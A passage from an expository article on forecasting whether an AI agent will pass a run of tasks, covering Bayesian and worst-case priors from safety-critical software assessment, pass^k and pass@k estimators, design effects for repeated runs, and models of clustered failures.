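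The operator may not know how many tasks are coming. Rahrouh shows that planning for the average number is cautious. The probability of passing all n tasks is a convex function of n, so by Jensen's inequality it is at least as high for a random number of tasks as for a fixed number with the same mean. When tasks arrive at random at a steady rate, the difference is tiny. After 20 tests with no failures, the probability is 0.806 for an average of five tasks and 0.800 for exactly five.

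A target such as 95% is often arbitrary, and Rahrouh also derives the number of tests from costs. Suppose that each test costs c and that a failure during the run ends it at a cost of C. With b = 1 and a = 0, the expected total cost after N clean tests is

c × N + C × n/(N + n).

The first term rises with N and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives N = √(C × n/c) − n. If a test costs $1 and a ruined run of 20 tasks costs $10,000, the best number of tests is 427. The expected total is then about $874, and the all-pass probability is 0.955. The operator doesn't have to choose that probability in advance. If a ruined run costs no more than 20 tests, the best number of tests is zero.

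If work can continue after a failure and each failure costs F, the expected number of failures is n/(N + 1), and the best number of tests is √(F × n/c) − 1. If each failure costs $100, the best number is 44. In both cases, the best number of tests grows roughly with the square root of the cost of failure, so a hundredfold increase in that cost justifies only about ten times as much testing. The calculation assumes that every test will pass, so it leaves out the chance of finding a fault in time to repair it, which is often the main reason to test.

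### What a failure does to the requirement

A failure in the test raises the second parameter of the posterior from b to b + 1, and the approximate forecast becomes (N/(N+n))^(b+1). With a flat prior, one failure therefore about doubles the number of tests needed, and two about triple it. A 95% forecast over 20 tasks requires 379 tests with no failures, 770 with one and 1,160 with two. The agent that passed 48 of 50 would have to pass the next 1,110 tasks in a row before its operator could make that forecast.

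Littlewood and Wright encountered this problem in discussions about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency (*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, 1997). The design target was a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 per demand, where a demand is a situation that requires a shutdown. Under a flat prior, 4,602 demands without failure give a 99% posterior probability that the software meets the target.

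They compared this requirement, a bound on the failure probability, with requirements for a forecast. They chose the forecasts so that each of them also needs exactly 4,602 clean demands, one being a 99% chance (0.990105, to be exact) of no failure in the next 46. The requirements separate as soon as something fails:

| Failures in the test | Total demands for the bound | Total demands for the 46-demand forecast |
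|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 5 | 13,104 | 27,734 |

Littlewood and Wright prefer the forecast to a bound because the forecast averages over all possible failure probabilities, including high ones. A 99% bound of 0.001 leaves a 1% chance that the failure probability is between 0.001 and 1, and does not account for how high it could be within that range.

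Engineers would normally repair the fault after a failure, which makes it less obvious that the failure should still count. The regulator's first idea was to treat the repaired software as new and require the full original test again. Littlewood and Wright show that this rule can be too lenient, even though it gives no credit for the demands that passed before the failure. A system that keeps retaking the same test will eventually pass it, however unreliable it is and even if nobody repairs anything. An early failure is also evidence about the rest of the software, since it may point to poor development or a design that is too complex.

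Their alternative keeps the whole record, including the failure, and assumes that the repair improved nothing. Their reason is that nobody knows how much the repaired fault contributed to the failure probability. In the small amount of data available, the contributions of individual faults varied by several orders of magnitude, and some were very small. Under the forecast requirement, this assumption always makes the next test longer than the first. Even if the failure comes on the last of the 4,602 demands, the repaired system must handle 4,627 more without failing. Under the bound, it would have to handle only 2,033 more after a failure that late.

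The rule is conservative about the benefits of a repair but ignores the possibility that the repair introduces a new fault worse than the old one. Littlewood and Wright concede that their model is not conservative enough for this reason. The agent's operator faces the same problem after rewriting an instruction in response to a failed task, because the new instruction may affect every other task.

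### The worst forecast that fits a few stated beliefs

All the forecasts described so far need a complete prior, and few people can honestly supply one. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) observe that experts judge probabilities well mainly where they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and almost never learns their true failure probabilities.

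Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced the approach, which has four steps:

1. The assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence can support, such as the probability that q lies below some value.
2. The method considers every prior that agrees with those beliefs.
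3. It updates each of these priors on the test record and calculates the forecast.
4. It reports the lowest forecast in the set.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a related idea for language models when they give the parameters of their priors as ranges.

The set of priors in step 2 is infinite, but Salako and Muhammad (2025) prove in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the minimum can be found by searching only the priors that put all of each interval's probability on a single point. With three intervals, the search is over three numbers, one point in each interval.

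Suppose that the agent has passed 50 tasks out of 50, and that its operator will say only that there is an even chance that q is at most 0.001. The worst prior puts that half of the probability at 0.001 itself, the least favourable value allowed. The other half can go anywhere above 0.001:

| Where the other half of the prior lies | Next 20 all pass |
|---|---|
| q = 0.002 | 0.971 |
| q = 0.022 | 0.893 |
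| q = 0.1 | 0.976 |

An agent with a failure probability of q = 0.002 per task would rarely fail any of the next 20 tasks. With q = 0.1 it would usually fail at least one, but it would almost never have passed all 50 tests, so the clean record nearly rules that value out. The value of q that lowers the forecast most lies between these two, high enough to make a failure in the next 20 tasks a real risk and low enough that the agent could plausibly have passed the first 50. The conservative forecast uses this value and gives a probability of 0.893 that the agent passes all 20.

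That is higher than the 0.718 from the flat prior, even though it is a worst case, because the operator has stated a far more favourable belief than the flat prior contains. The flat prior gives q ≤ 0.001 a probability of only 0.1%. The method is conservative only about what the operator leaves unstated. In a fair comparison, the operator would state just one fact that is true of the flat prior, such as a 1% chance that q is at most 0.01. The worst forecast is then 0.343, so more than half of the 0.718 came from details of the flat prior that the operator may never have meant to assert.

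Salako and Muhammad made this comparison for the reactor example. They divided the possible values of q into three intervals, from 0 to one in a million, from there to a cut-off, and from the cut-off to 1. Each interval got the probability that the flat prior gives it. They then calculated how many demands would support the same 99% forecast for the next 46:

| Prior beliefs | Total demands, no failures | Total demands, one failure |
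|---|---|---|
| Complete flat prior | 4,602 | 9,229 |
| Three intervals, cut-off at 1 in 10,000 | 46,861 | 52,320 |
| Three intervals, cut-off at 1 in 50,000 | 39,294 | 59,357 |
| Three intervals, cut-off at 1 in 100,000 | 40,440 | 62,567 |

With no failures, the assessor who states only the three probabilities needs 8.5 to 10 times as many demands as one who accepts the whole flat prior. The multiple falls to roughly 6 to 7 with one failure and levels off near 5.5 by nine failures. The first assessor needs more demands because they don't say how the probability is spread within each interval. An assessor who can justify finer intervals needs fewer, and as the intervals shrink, the worst forecast approaches the ordinary one.

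The cut-off also matters after a failure. The worst prior puts all the probability of the lowest interval at q = 0, which a failure rules out. If the assessor has stated only two intervals, the remaining probability lies at a single point in the upper interval, which can be arbitrarily close to q = 1. The worst forecast is then zero, however many thousands of demands the system has handled correctly.

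A third interval prevents this, because the probability assigned to it cannot move above the cut-off. That probability can still lie at the cut-off, so the forecast can never exceed (1 − cut-off)^n. For the agent, after one failure, no amount of testing can support a 95% forecast for 20 tasks unless the operator has stated some belief that q lies between a positive value and about 0.0026.

Salako and Muhammad argue that a forecast of zero shows that the stated beliefs are too weak to rule out an unfavourable claim, and they reject the complaint that it is absurd. Zero can fairly be read as a warning, but it is not a realistic forecast. They also say that the worst-case priors, which put all their probability on a few points, do not represent the assessor's own beliefs. The worst prior changes with the question, so an assessor who wants conservative forecasts for 20 tasks and for 50 has to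 run the search twice. The method as described here also still relies on independent outcomes. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that this assumption can make assessments extremely optimistic.

### A prior probability that the system never fails

A beta prior with positive parameters gives zero probability to θ = 1, the case in which the system never fails. This may be too pessimistic for simple software that engineers have inspected closely or proved correct. Strigini and Povyakalo propose that the assessor state a probability P that the software is free of faults and treat everything else conservatively.

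The worst case is easy to calculate when the future run is as long as the test. Let o be the odds P/(1 − P), and let x be the chance that a faulty system passes all N tests. It passes N more with the same chance, so the forecast is

(o + x²)/(o + x).

This has a minimum of 2x, at x = √(o² + o) − o. The worst forecast is 0.83 if P is 0.5, and 0.97 if P is 0.9. The flat prior, which gives perfection zero probability, gives about 0.50. In their example, a carmaker that has P = 0.5 for a safety-critical system and sees no failures across its fleet for a year could claim a probability of more than 80% that the next year will also be failure-free.

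However long the run, the probability of passing every task is at least P, the probability that the system has no faults, because a fault-free system passes any number of tasks. This holds for any mix of tasks within the range that the claim of perfection covers.

The conservative treatment of the faulty case is important because a prior that looks pessimistic can give an optimistic forecast. An assessor might instead assume that if the software has faults, every value of q is equally likely, which gives faulty software an average failure probability of one half. Strigini and Povyakalo call this apparent caution deceptive. Software that bad would fail almost at once, so a short clean test is enough to dismiss it. With P = 0.5 and 50 clean tasks, this prior gives a 0.98 probability of perfection and a 0.99 probability that the next 50 tasks will all succeed, compared with 0.83 under the worst-case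 prior.

A single failure proves that the system is not perfect, so the argument no longer holds and the worst forecast drops to zero. The argument's proponents consider this an advantage. When a product reputed to be faultless fails, its owners usually take it out of service and investigate, and they no longer rely on the old case for its safety.

Justifying a value for P is harder. An organisation might point to its earlier products, but it knows only that nobody has found a fault in them so far, which doesn't show they were perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest replacing perfection with a failure probability very close to zero, a claim that past operation can support. Even then, the evidence may be weak. Littlewood and Strigini applied the rule of succession to development methods, which gives a method with five successes in five uses a one-in-seven chance of falling short on the next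 product. They doubted that the enthusiasm of a method's supporters could justify much more confidence than that.

The case is even weaker for the agent, because nobody can prove a language model correct without a complete specification. An operator who gave the agent a P of 0.5 would be assuming, with little support, that every forecast should be at least 50%.

### When an ordinary prior is enough

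The flat prior is still a reasonable choice for routine work. Littlewood and Wright defend it partly because it gives almost the same result as the classical confidence bound, which uses no prior. For the same target, the classical method requires 4,603 demands without a failure and the flat prior requires 4,602. The difference is exactly one demand for any number of failures. A forecaster who distrusts priors but accepts classical bounds has little reason to object to the flat prior.

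The choice of prior also matters less when the test is long compared with the run. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that the next 20 tasks all pass is 0.990 under the Jeffreys prior, 0.980 under the flat prior and 0.961 under Beta(1, 2). An operator can use any of the three to decide whether to start an ordinary batch, but the choice still matters if one failure would be a disaster, because the chance of at least one failure ranges from 1% to 4%. Further clean testing lowers this chance under all three priors without changing the ratio between them much.

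Worst-case forecasts can lead an operator to turn down profitable work. The earlier batch of 20, which earned $150 if perfect and lost $100 if spoiled, broke even at an all-pass probability of 0.40. After 50 clean tests, the flat prior gives a probability of 0.718 and an expected gain of about $80. The worst-case probability for an operator who states a single belief is 0.343, which implies that the operator should decline the batch. If the flat prior is roughly right, this caution gives up expected profit on every such batch, though it might be justified for a reactor.

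Strigini and Povyakalo advise an assessor with strong reasons for a particular prior to use it, and also to calculate the worst case to see how much the forecast depends on that prior. The agent's operator would then report both 0.718 and the worst case of 0.343 for the next 20 tasks, and would know that 50 tests without a failure cannot alone eliminate the difference between the two figures.

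## New tasks versus repeats of the same task

All the forecasts so far have been for new tasks, each drawn separately from the kind of work that the agent does. An operator may also care about repeats, such as the same report every month or the same refund request from eight customers. An agent's average score can be a good guide to how it will do on new tasks but of very little use for predicting how it will do on repeats.

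Two hypothetical agents each pass 80% of tasks on average. The uniform agent has an 80% chance of passing each task. The all-or-nothing agent passes the same 80% of tasks on every attempt and always fails the rest.

| Forecast | Uniform agent | All-or-nothing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eight new tasks all pass | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| Eight runs of one random task all pass | 0.168 | 0.80 |
| At least one of eight runs of one random task passes | over 0.999 | 0.80 |

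Either agent has an independent 0.8 chance of passing each new task, so its chance of passing eight in a row is 0.8^8, or about 0.168. If the eight runs are all on one randomly chosen task, the all-or-nothing agent has a 0.8 chance of passing all eight, because it passes every run if the task is one it can do.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of the 507 tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench, a benchmark of office jobs such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 58.3% of its runs and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 passed 57.4%, so each has a chance of roughly 2 in 100,000 of passing 20 different tasks in a row. Their results differed much more when the same task was repeated. GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 runs on 231 tasks, compared with 68 for Kimi-K3, but Kimi-K3 passed at least once on 476 tasks,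 compared with 360 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra is therefore the better choice for an operator who needs the same job to work every time, and Kimi-K3 is better for one who can check the results and retry.

A test that runs each task once cannot reveal this difference, because both imaginary agents would score about 80%. Running each task twice reveals it quickly, because the uniform agent gets the same result both times on only 68% of tasks, while the all-or-nothing agent does so on every task.

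The agent that passed 48 of 50 tasks also ran each task only once, so its record doesn't show how much its chance of passing varies from task to task. Under a flat prior, its chance of passing all 20 new tasks is 0.364. Its chance of passing one randomly chosen task in all 20 runs could be anywhere from 0.364, if all tasks are equally hard for it, to 0.942, if it always passes or always fails any given task.

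### pass^k and pass@k

Let θᵢ be the chance that the agent passes task i on a single run. The success probability θ of the earlier sections is the average of θᵢ over tasks. Researchers who test agents repeatedly report two other averages:

- pass^k, the average of θᵢ^k, is the probability that k runs of a random task all succeed.
- pass@k, the average of 1 − (1 − θᵢ)^k, is the probability that at least one of them does.

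pass@k was already common in research on code generation when τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, introduced pass^k in 2024. By Jensen's inequality, pass^k is never below θ^k, the chance of passing k new tasks when θ is known. It equals θ^k only if all tasks are equally hard.

Nobody observes θᵢ, so both averages have to come from counts. Suppose the agent succeeds in c out of m runs of a task. There are C(m, k) ways to pick k of those runs, and C(c, k) of them contain only successes. If the runs are independent, any particular k of them all succeed with probability θᵢ^k, so the expected share of all-success picks is also θᵢ^k. That makes

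C(c, k) / C(m, k)

an unbiased estimator of θᵢ^k, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment is exactly right. The same argument applied to failures gives 1 − C(m−c, k)/C(m, k) for pass@k. Averaging either one over the tasks in a benchmark gives the published score.

According to *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, pass^k can be read as a probability for new attempts only if, given the task and a fixed set-up, the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success.

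### Eight successes in ten runs

Suppose that an agent has succeeded in 8 of 10 runs of one task, and its operator wants the probability that the next 8 runs will all succeed. Three methods give

- 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × … × 1/3 = 0.022 with the unbiased estimator,
- 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.168 with the plug-in forecast,
- 9/12 × 10/13 × 11/14 × … × 16/19 = 0.170 with a flat prior.

The gap arises because the unbiased estimator works as if the operator picked eight of the ten old runs without putting any back. Each success picked makes the two failures a larger share of the remaining runs, so after seven successes the chance of an eighth is one in three. Future runs are not drawn from that pool, so a success in one does not leave fewer successes for the rest. Under the flat prior, it makes another success slightly more likely.

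It may seem odd that an unbiased estimator can be so far out. The table shows how it gets its average right when θᵢ is really 0.8:

| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of this count if θᵢ = 0.8 | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in | Flat-prior forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20% | 0 | 0.058 | 0.085 |
| 8 | 30% | 0.022 | 0.168 | 0.170 |
| 9 | 27% | 0.200 | 0.430 | 0.322 |
| 10 | 11% | 1 | 1 | 0.579 |

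Out of 1,000 such tasks, about 107 would get an estimate of 1, 268 would get 0.2, 302 would get 0.022 and the remaining 322 would get 0. The average is 0.168, which is correct, but the individual estimates range from 0 to 1 even though every task has the same chance. These errors cancel over a large benchmark, but not for an operator with only one task.

The flat-prior forecast is right for repeats of a single task if θᵢ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. If it were, then among tasks with 8 successes in 10 runs, the next eight runs would all succeed 17% of the time.

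*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and mistakenly reads the 0.022 as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. If all eight users bring the task the agent was tested on, the chance is about 0.17, nearly eight times as high. If they bring eight different tasks, ten runs of a single task are hardly enough to estimate the chance, but ten trials on ten different tasks would again give an estimate of about 0.17.

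The estimator errs in the other direction after a perfect record. Agarwal and colleagues also reran a customer-support agent 16 times on each combination of task and simulated customer. Where it succeeded every time, they report a pass^8 of 1.00 and call the agent perfectly reliable, but the flat-prior probability that the next eight runs all succeed is 0.68. On a task about refund eligibility, pass^8 was 0.23 for 14 successes and 0.50 for 15. The flat-prior forecasts are 0.30 and 0.45, so the gap narrows when there are twice as many runs as the forecast covers.

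A measured pass^k of zero can understate the true value. In one setting of *Bank-World*, with eight attempts at each of 25 tasks, a Gemini model had a pass^4 of 12.9% but a pass^8 of 0%, because it never passed any task all eight times. If its true pass^4 is 12.9%, its true pass^8 must be at least 1.7%, by Jensen's inequality. A simple fix is to treat "all eight attempts pass" as a single test result. The model then has 0 passes in 25 tests, and the rule of succession gives it a 1/27, or 3.7%, chance of passing the next task on all eight attempts. Claude Opus passed 6 of the 25 tasks on every attempt, so the same rule gives it a 26% chance.

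Li and colleagues avoid the zeros by using the plug-in estimator, the average of (c/m)^k, but chance variation in c pushes this average up. In the example with θᵢ = 0.8, the plug-in averages 0.287 instead of 0.168. For Kimi-K3, Li and colleagues report a plug-in pass^20 of 17.6%, while the unbiased figure is 13.4% (68 of 507 tasks). The unbiased estimator is the better choice for the average over a benchmark, but for a single task the operator needs a posterior.

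### A model with two levels

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* supplies such a posterior for every prompt but treats the prompts as independent, so a forecaster can't use results on 99 prompts to predict the result on the hundredth. This simplification is reasonable for a fixed benchmark, but a forecast for new tasks needs some assumption about how they relate to the tested ones.

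A two-level model makes the connection by assuming that each task's θᵢ comes from a common distribution, Beta(α, β), and that the runs of a task are independent given its θᵢ. The subscriber model described earlier has the same structure, with customers in place of tasks. Beta(α, β) describes real differences in difficulty between tasks, so it would stay spread out even if the forecaster knew everything about the agent. The prior Beta(a, b) described only the forecaster's uncertainty about θ.

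Two numbers summarise the distribution of difficulty. One is its mean, θ = α/(α+β). The other is the correlation between two runs of the same task,

ρ = Var(θᵢ) / (θ(1−θ)) = 1/(α+β+1).

The uniform agent has ρ = 0 and the all-or-nothing agent has ρ = 1. To estimate α and β, the forecaster uses the probability of c successes in m runs of a task,

C(m, c) × B(α+c, β+m−c) / B(α, β),

which is the beta-binomial formula again. Multiplying these probabilities over all tasks gives the likelihood of the whole test. The forecaster can pick the α and β that maximise it or, better, give them a prior and average over their posterior.

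Once α and β are known, the forecasts follow:

- k new tasks all pass with probability θ^k.
- k runs of one new task all pass with probability B(α+k, β)/B(α, β), which is the model's pass^k.
- k more runs of a task with c successes in m runs all pass with probability B(α+c+k, β+m−c)/B(α+c, β+m−c).
- For a mixture, the forecaster works out the probability for each different task and multiplies them together.

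For an agent halfway between the two extremes, with θ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. Its forecasts for the next eight runs depend heavily on how many different tasks they contain:

| The next eight runs | All pass |
|---|---|
| Eight new tasks, once each | 0.168 |
| Four new tasks, twice each | 0.269 |
| Two new tasks, four times each | 0.408 |
| One new task, eight times | 0.561 |
| Four new tasks, and four runs of a task with 8 successes in 10 | 0.187 |

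The expected number of passes is 6.4 in every row, so an operator can ignore the distinction when planning only for the average number of repairs, but not when every task in the batch must pass.

The model also improves the forecast for a task the agent has already attempted. After 10 successes in 10 runs, the probability that the next eight runs all succeed is 0.892, compared with 0.579 under the flat prior. After 8 successes in 10 runs, it is 0.257, compared with 0.170 under the flat prior. Results on the other tasks show that most tasks are either very easy or nearly impossible for this agent, which makes it more plausible that a perfect record comes from an easy task.

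When α and β are themselves uncertain, simulation is easier than algebra:

1. Draw α and β from their posterior.
2. Draw one θᵢ for each different task in the run, from Beta(α, β) if the task is new and from Beta(α+c, β+m−c) if the agent has passed it c times in m.
3. Simulate every run of a task with that task's θᵢ.
4. Repeat many times and count how often everything passes.

In practice, few repeats are exact. Two customers who want the same refund will phrase the request differently, and web pages change between visits. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, using OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a pass^3 of 0.612 when the environment was the same in all three runs, and 0.557 when two of the runs had cosmetic changes. Kimi 2.5's score barely changed, from 0.357 to 0.355. A forecast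 based on exact reruns is therefore probably a little too high for repeats in actual use.

### Why repeated runs are not new tests

Suppose a tester runs each of M tasks m times. Putting the totals into the basic model as Mm independent tests overstates the evidence for a forecast about new tasks, because ten runs of one task reveal a lot about that task but little about the others.

The average of m runs of a randomly chosen task has variance

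θ(1−θ) × [ρ + (1−ρ)/m].

More runs shrink only the second term. Averaging over M tasks divides the whole expression by M, which gives

θ(1−θ)/(Mm) × [1 + (m−1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance of Mm independent tests. Survey statisticians call the second factor the design effect. They met the same problem when interviewing several people in each neighbourhood, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to a 1965 book by Kish. Dividing Mm by the design effect gives the effective number of tests, which never exceeds M/ρ, however large m becomes. With ρ = 0.5, for example, repeated runs of 50 tasks are equivalent to at most 100 independent tests.

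The correction for repeated runs of the same prompt can be large. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular people in their answers, the correlation within a prompt was 0.258 and there were about 20 runs per prompt. This gave a design effect of 5.90, so 2,400 runs provided about as much information as 407 independent runs. The study did not apply this correction when it compared models that had all answered the same prompts, because shared prompts make such a comparison more precise.

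Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark of questions whose answers draw on several documents. GPT-5 answered correctly in 77.3% of runs, and the correlation between runs on the same question was 0.496. With that correlation, the 3,200 runs estimate its accuracy about as precisely as 99 independent tests would. The paper correctly reports a margin of error of about ±8.5 percentage points. One of its formulas divides by the total number of runs, as if all were independent, and would give only ±1.5 points.

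When the number of runs is fixed, testing more tasks is therefore better than repeating the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that when the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. An operator who will use the agent only on a few known tasks should instead repeat those tasks. Estimating ρ requires at least two runs on some tasks.

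A forecaster can put the effective numbers of passes and failures into the basic model. Suppose an agent passes 480 of 500 runs, with 50 tasks run ten times each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, which leaves about 91 effective tests, with 87.3 passes and 3.6 failures. With a flat prior, the probability that the agent passes all of the next 20 new tasks is 0.395, whereas counting all 500 runs as independent would give 0.432.

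This is only an approximation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the design effect corrects a variance and that an effective number of tests, which usually isn't a whole number, isn't a real sample size. Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly with a beta-binomial, as the two-level model does.

The shortcut fails after a perfect test, because runs that all succeed give no information about ρ. If the agent had passed all 500 runs, treating them as independent would give a probability of 0.962 that it passes all of the next 20 new tasks. Counting each task once, as if ρ were 1, gives 0.718. Without other evidence about ρ, the lower figure is safer to report.

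Some published results leave out the counts needed for a correction. Kaur gives the example of the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them were harmful. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that lead to a harmful response, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which Kaur thinks is what matters to users.

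The meaning of ρ depends on how a study grouped its results, so a value from one study may not apply to another. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), ρ measures differences between configurations of an agent on one task, so it cannot be used to measure differences between tasks. Repeated scores can also be correlated. If a language model grades one answer ten times, the ten verdicts are not independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same design effect to such verdicts, separately for right and wrong answers. Pooling the two groups would make an accurate grader's verdicts look highly correlated merely because it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

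### How much results vary between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's benchmark score changes when the whole test is repeated. They collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, using three models, two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two temperature settings. Each combination of model, scaffold and temperature ran ten times on every task, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Scores still varied at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most likely next word.

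That spread is still too small to use as the error bar for new tasks, because all ten runs used the same 500 issues. The model Devstral-2 with the simpler scaffold averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. Drawing a new sample of 500 issues for each run would give a standard deviation of about 2.2 points.

The experiments also offer a check on the two-level model. Its two parameters can be fitted to an agent's average score and one value of pass^k, and the fitted model then predicts other values:

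| Agent and benchmark | Used for the fit | Fitted ρ | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OSWorld | pass^1 57.6%, pass^3 45.4% | 0.67 | pass^10 35%, pass@10 79% | about 36% and 78% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-Bench-Verified | pass^1 63.5%, pass^5 49.1% | 0.71 | pass@5 77% | 76% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-Bench-Verified | pass^1 34.4%, pass^5 15.5% | 0.56 | pass@5 56% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ThinkingBox-Bench | pass^1 58.3%, pass^20 45.6% | 0.85 | pass@20 71% | 71% |
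| Kimi-K3, ThinkingBox-Bench | pass^1 57.4%, pass^20 13.4% | 0.43 | pass@20 94% | 94% |

The predictions are good for such a simple model. The one for DeepSWE-preview is off by three points. The prediction for GPT-5 is the hardest, since it extrapolates from three runs to ten. Predictions for hundreds of runs would depend on the few tasks with θᵢ very close to 0 or 1, where it is much harder to check whether a beta distribution fits.

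The fitted correlations are high, and so are most of those Mustahsan and colleagues measured directly, which ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES and from 0.30 to 0.77 on the general-assistant benchmark GAIA. For agents like these, multiplying the average score by itself would badly underestimate the chance of succeeding on every repeat of a task. For GPT-5 on OSWorld, it would give a pass^10 of 0.4% instead of 36%.

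Mustahsan and colleagues suggest using ρ to choose between agents with similar accuracy, which makes sense if repeats matter. But a high ρ does not mean that an agent is good. An agent with a 0.99 chance of success on every task is excellent, yet its ρ is zero because its chance of success does not vary between tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure without this problem, the average of (2θᵢ − 1)². This average is 0.96 for that agent, 0.36 for the uniform agent and 1 for the all-or-nothing agent.

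They ran 15 models five times on each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks. Consistency was low for all of them and had improved little over two years of releases, while accuracy had risen considerably. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The true consistency values are probably lower still, because using only five runs biases the measure upward. A task with θᵢ = 0.5 should score zero, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

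Some of the variation comes from how the tasks are worded. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld instructions to state clearly what the scoring script would check, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 0.454 to 0.576. Removing randomness from the model itself raised pass^3 for two smaller agents and lowered it for another. An operator who wants dependable repeats may therefore gain more from clearer instructions than from a lower temperature. After changing the instructions, the operator has to estimate θ and ρ again, because the earlier test results were obtained with the old ones.

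## When outcomes depend on one another

Suppose an agent passes every task while its booking tool is working and fails every task while the tool is down, which happens on 5% of days. On a random day its success probability θ is 0.95, and an operator with years of records may know that figure. If the agent does 20 tasks on 20 separate days, it passes them all with probability 0.95^20, or 0.358. If it does all 20 on one day, the probability is 0.95. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but when the agent does all the tasks on one day, it fails either all 20 or none.

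Knowing θ is therefore not enough for a forecast, because the outcomes are not independent given θ. Uncertainty about θ also creates dependence, but only because each result is evidence about θ and so changes the forecast for the next. The beta-binomial formula includes only this second kind of dependence, which fades as the test grows. More testing does not remove the dependence in the outage example.

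Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues make the same distinction. In their model, results on Python tasks affect the forecast for C++ tasks because the two draw on shared skills. The shared skills link the two unknown success probabilities, but individual outcomes are still independent once both probabilities are known.

### How failures come to cluster

An outage is one condition that many tasks can share. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one from August 2025, when a bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The bug affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Routing was "sticky", so once a request went to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of users of the coding agent Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. An operator who knew only the average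 rate of bad responses would have badly misjudged the chance of getting several in a row.

Failures also cluster when an agent carries something over from one task to the next. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentRewind* that an early error can spread through both the agent's context (the text it can see) and the state of its environment, and that later actions may not easily reverse it. For example, if an agent edits a file incorrectly, it can fail every later task that depends on that file.

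Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how errors in a language model's context affect its later answers. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them at every turn to add the number for one word to a running total. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The effect persisted in larger models, but not in models that reason at length before answering.

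Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history had no errors. A long session can therefore lower θ as well as make outcomes depend on one another. The experiment measured turns within one task, but an agent that handles many tasks in one session also has its earlier mistakes in its context.

Finally, similar requests may arrive together. If a price change prompts forty customers to ask the same question in one afternoon, those tasks are nearly repeats of one task, even if the year's mix of tasks matches the test. Failures in conventional software cluster in the same way when a series of neighbouring inputs passes through a region that triggers a fault.

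### Klotz's model

Klotz published a model of clustered outcomes in 1973. Salako and Zhao chose it for *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2023) because it is the simplest model they know that allows dependence, keeps the overall failure rate constant and includes independence as a special case.

The model has two parameters. One is the failure probability q = 1 − θ. The other, λ, is the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance that a pass is followed by a failure then has to be

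(1 − λ) × q/(1 − q),

since otherwise the failure rate would drift away from q. The correlation between neighbouring outcomes is (λ − q)/(1 − q). It is zero when λ = q, positive when failures cluster and negative when failures and passes tend to alternate.

To pass n tasks in a row, the agent has to pass the first and then follow a pass with another pass n − 1 times. The all-pass probability is

(1 − q) × [1 − (1 − λ) × q/(1 − q)]^(n−1).

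Take a failure rate of 5% and a 50% chance of failing again after a failure. A failure follows a pass only 2.6% of the time, so 20 tasks all pass with probability 0.95 × 0.9737^19, or 0.572. Under independence the figure is 0.358. The expected number of failures is exactly one either way, but its distribution is very different:

| Failures in 20 tasks | Independent | Clustered, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
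| 0 | 35.8% | 57.2% |
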